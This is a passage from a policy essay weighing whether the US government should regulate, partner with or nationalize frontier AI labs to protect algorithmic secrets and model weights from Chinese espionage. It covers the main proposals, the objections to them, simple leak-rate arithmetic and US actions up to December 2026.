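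A description of a method takes up much less data than a model's weights, so a spy service that can steal the weights can presumably steal the methods too. That makes the second premise plausible for the most determined attacks. But governments also lose secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, and three years later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools.

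The argument for government control shows only that labs may need the state's help. Aschenbrenner wants AGI secrets to get the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, but shareholder-owned companies, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics, build both.

The case for compulsory rules is stronger than the case for government ownership. A rule that binds every lab removes the disadvantage a lab faces when it tightens security alone. Harris and Harris quote a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders expected only a minor penalty for poor security but feared losing the race if they slowed down. Harris and Harris add that China may know more about American labs than the US government does, because US agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies. Binding standards and inspections would address both problems.

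### From voluntary standards to nationalization

| Measure | What the government does | What it protects best | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Publishes guidance that labs may follow | Servers and documents, against ordinary criminals | Whatever a lab finds too costly to guard |
| Help with security | Shares intelligence and tests the labs' defences | Networks and weights, against foreign hackers | Conversations and insiders |
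| Mandatory vetting and clearances | Checks staff and punishes leaks | Methods in the heads of staff | Model outputs and published research |
| Classification of research | Makes it a crime to disclose whole subjects | New methods, including ones a lab would like to publish | Rediscovery abroad |
| Public-private partnership | Funds and guards shared sites for the most sensitive work | Unreleased models and the methods behind them | Companies' work outside those sites |
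| Full nationalization | Owns the labs and decides what they release | Methods, weights and, if it ends public sales, outputs | Rediscovery abroad |

Classification would need a new legal basis. The current executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, not methods that a private lab invents with its own money. Congress could extend the government's power by law, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1946, or the government could write secrecy rules into contracts.

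The nuclear precedent also shows the limits of classification. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Secrecy laws could not protect a design that an outsider could work out, and Chinese AI researchers have far more resources than Morland had.

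### The main proposals

Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He suggested a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with its contractors, and did not expect outright nationalization. The core researchers would move to a secure site. The conditions listed in Situational Awareness include data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, constant monitoring of staff and less freedom to quit.

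He wants the same protection for the data centres that run finished models. A data centre with no internet connection could not serve ordinary customers. The strictest version of his plan would therefore end the sales that fund much of the labs' research, unless the labs kept a separate, less secure business.

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in November 2024 urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supply. These measures were meant to speed up American research and don't deal with theft, though people often cite the recommendation alongside Aschenbrenner's argument. More spending on badly guarded labs could even give spies more to steal.

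Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They say all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and that lab insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. Their sources are mostly anonymous, parts of their published report are redacted, and no public case confirms regular theft of weights. The claim may still be true, but this evidence alone is too weak to justify taking over an industry.

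Harris and Harris would start with a new data centre, because many existing ones contain Chinese-made parts that could hide surveillance equipment. Their project would also disrupt rival countries' AI projects, which goes well beyond protecting secrets. They ask whether the government should nationalize the labs or hire them under contract, and call for a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons.

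Belfield proposes that companies, the United States and its allies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Companies and allies would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks the partnership would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American project. Large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for it, as they would for his proposal to monitor chips, so the algorithmic secrets that need the partnership's protection could also undermine it. An alliance would also give more governments access to the secrets.

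Other arguments for public control are unrelated to China and do not depend on the value of algorithmic secrets. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a dangerous technology should not belong to a few very rich men (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026), and later explained that he meant confiscation, not a bailout (*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, 2026). Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes milder options, including golden shares, which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

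### Objections and replies

#### Concentration of power

A state that controlled the most capable AI could use it against its own citizens or political opponents, and secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the full story only after he became president. Aschenbrenner replies that a company's chief executive with the same power would be even less accountable. Harris and Harris propose checks to stop any one person or group from using the technology alone.

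Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists or other rogue actors as low under a national project and high under light regulation. But they rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high under a national project and medium under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. These are the judgements of two MIRI researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt and so have no stake in defending either option.

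#### Slower research

Security clearances take time, and strict compartments slow research. Supporters can answer that merging the labs would pool their secrets. Suppose three labs each have a private method that doubles efficiency, and the methods solve different problems. A merged lab would have an eightfold gain instead of a twofold one. At fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the extra factor of four equals about six months of progress. That gain would come only once, and it would be smaller if the labs already know much of each other's work, while the slowdown would continue.

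In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer makes the broader free-market objection that every technological revolution brings calls for political control based on the same argument. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong, since few people think private companies should own nuclear weapons.

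#### One large target for spies

A merged project would put all three methods in one place, so one well-placed spy could gain an eightfold improvement instead of a twofold one. More people would also know each method. At the rates used earlier, a method known to 50 people has about a 7% chance of leaking, and one known to 150 people has about a 20% chance. Vetting that removed two-thirds of the compromised staff would bring the chance back to about 7%. The project could also keep the old teams apart, but it would then lose most of the benefit of merging them.

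#### Provoking China

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a national race are reasons against one. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, China would have strong reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, which would raise the risk of war. The paper adds that a race would make people more likely to lose control of AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

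Some critics of a secret government project describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that both held back, and races only because it fears the other will. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a two-sided race at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. A secret government project would make it harder for the two sides to trust each other to hold back.

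Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, and point to Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices. Those plans show that China wants a large AI industry, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

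This objection is stronger against some measures than others. A crash programme that also aimed to disrupt Chinese projects would alarm Beijing, but background checks and better-protected servers hardly would, because they don't reveal any plan for military dominance.

#### Distillation and independent invention

Government control of the labs would not stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries, and it would stop distillation only if the government also restricted who could use the models. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations fall under five headings, including sharing information about threats and imposing costs on illicit extraction, but none of the headings covers taking control of American labs.

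Supporters of a state project could answer that it would not have to sell its models. In the earlier formula, keeping a method in-house for a year instead of four months raises the value of secrecy from five months to 13. But a private lab could also get this gain by withholding its models, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### What governments had done by December 2026

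The US government had made protecting American technology one of its aims but had not taken control of any lab. The July 2025 AI Action Plan treated intellectual property protection and national security screening as tools against foreign adversaries, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). An executive order of 2 June 2026 made it policy to protect American intellectual property from "adversarial exploitation and theft", in the words of Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

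The June order's practical measures focused on cyber risks. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). It also disclaimed any power to require licences for developing or releasing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

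On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on dangerous or unintended behaviour, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concerns the theft of methods or weights. The accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it does not create a common government-appointed auditor.

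Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role. It will not act as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), so it is very different from a Manhattan Project.

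The Super Intelligence Force's work could help protect secrets, though that is not one of its stated aims. Its charter calls for a review of how agencies learn about breaches and hacks, and of how to improve the response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Such a review might have mattered in 2023, when OpenAI did not tell the FBI that a hacker had entered its messaging system.

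California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models, and Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but not how they secure training methods. It lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish.

On 30 November the labs themselves asked for more government control. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, Amodei called for laws requiring independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture" because small companies, unlike large labs, could not afford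 the fixed costs of such rules. Mandatory security standards would face the same complaint, though Belfield's approach of regulating only the largest training runs would exempt most small developers.

These proposals are about safety rather than Chinese spying. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that the Congress elected in November could bar labs from training more powerful models until they fix weaknesses that expose their weights to theft. He expects support from both parties, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

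### How the value of secrets changes the case

If Chinese labs rediscover each method after a fixed delay, slower American research gradually uses up the one-time gain from stopping leaks. The table shows how long that gain would last for three different delays. A 10% slowdown might come from vetting and tighter access, and a 30% slowdown from a state-run project, though nobody has measured either.

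| Delay that secrecy causes | Gain lasts, with a 10% slowdown | Gain lasts, with a 30% slowdown | Measures it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 7 months | Voluntary standards and help with security |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3 years and 4 months | Binding security rules, and vetting for staff who know the main methods |
| 3 years | 30 years | 10 years | Classification or a joint project, and perhaps state ownership |

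If secrecy gains the US two months, a state project makes little sense, because it would take years to build and the methods it was meant to protect would be out of date before it opened. If the gain is five months, as in the earlier example, a 30% slowdown in US progress would cancel it in about 17 months.

A one-year lead would strengthen the case for government control, because it would give the leader the time for caution that Aschenbrenner wants. Even then, binding rules for private labs would probably provide most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks than a takeover.

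If algorithmic secrecy can give the United States a lead of several years, a government project becomes much easier to justify, but the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* also becomes more serious. China would have stronger reasons both to steal the secrets and to fear the United States keeping them. The project would therefore have to withstand sabotage as well as spying, and Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that waiting was safer than attacking.
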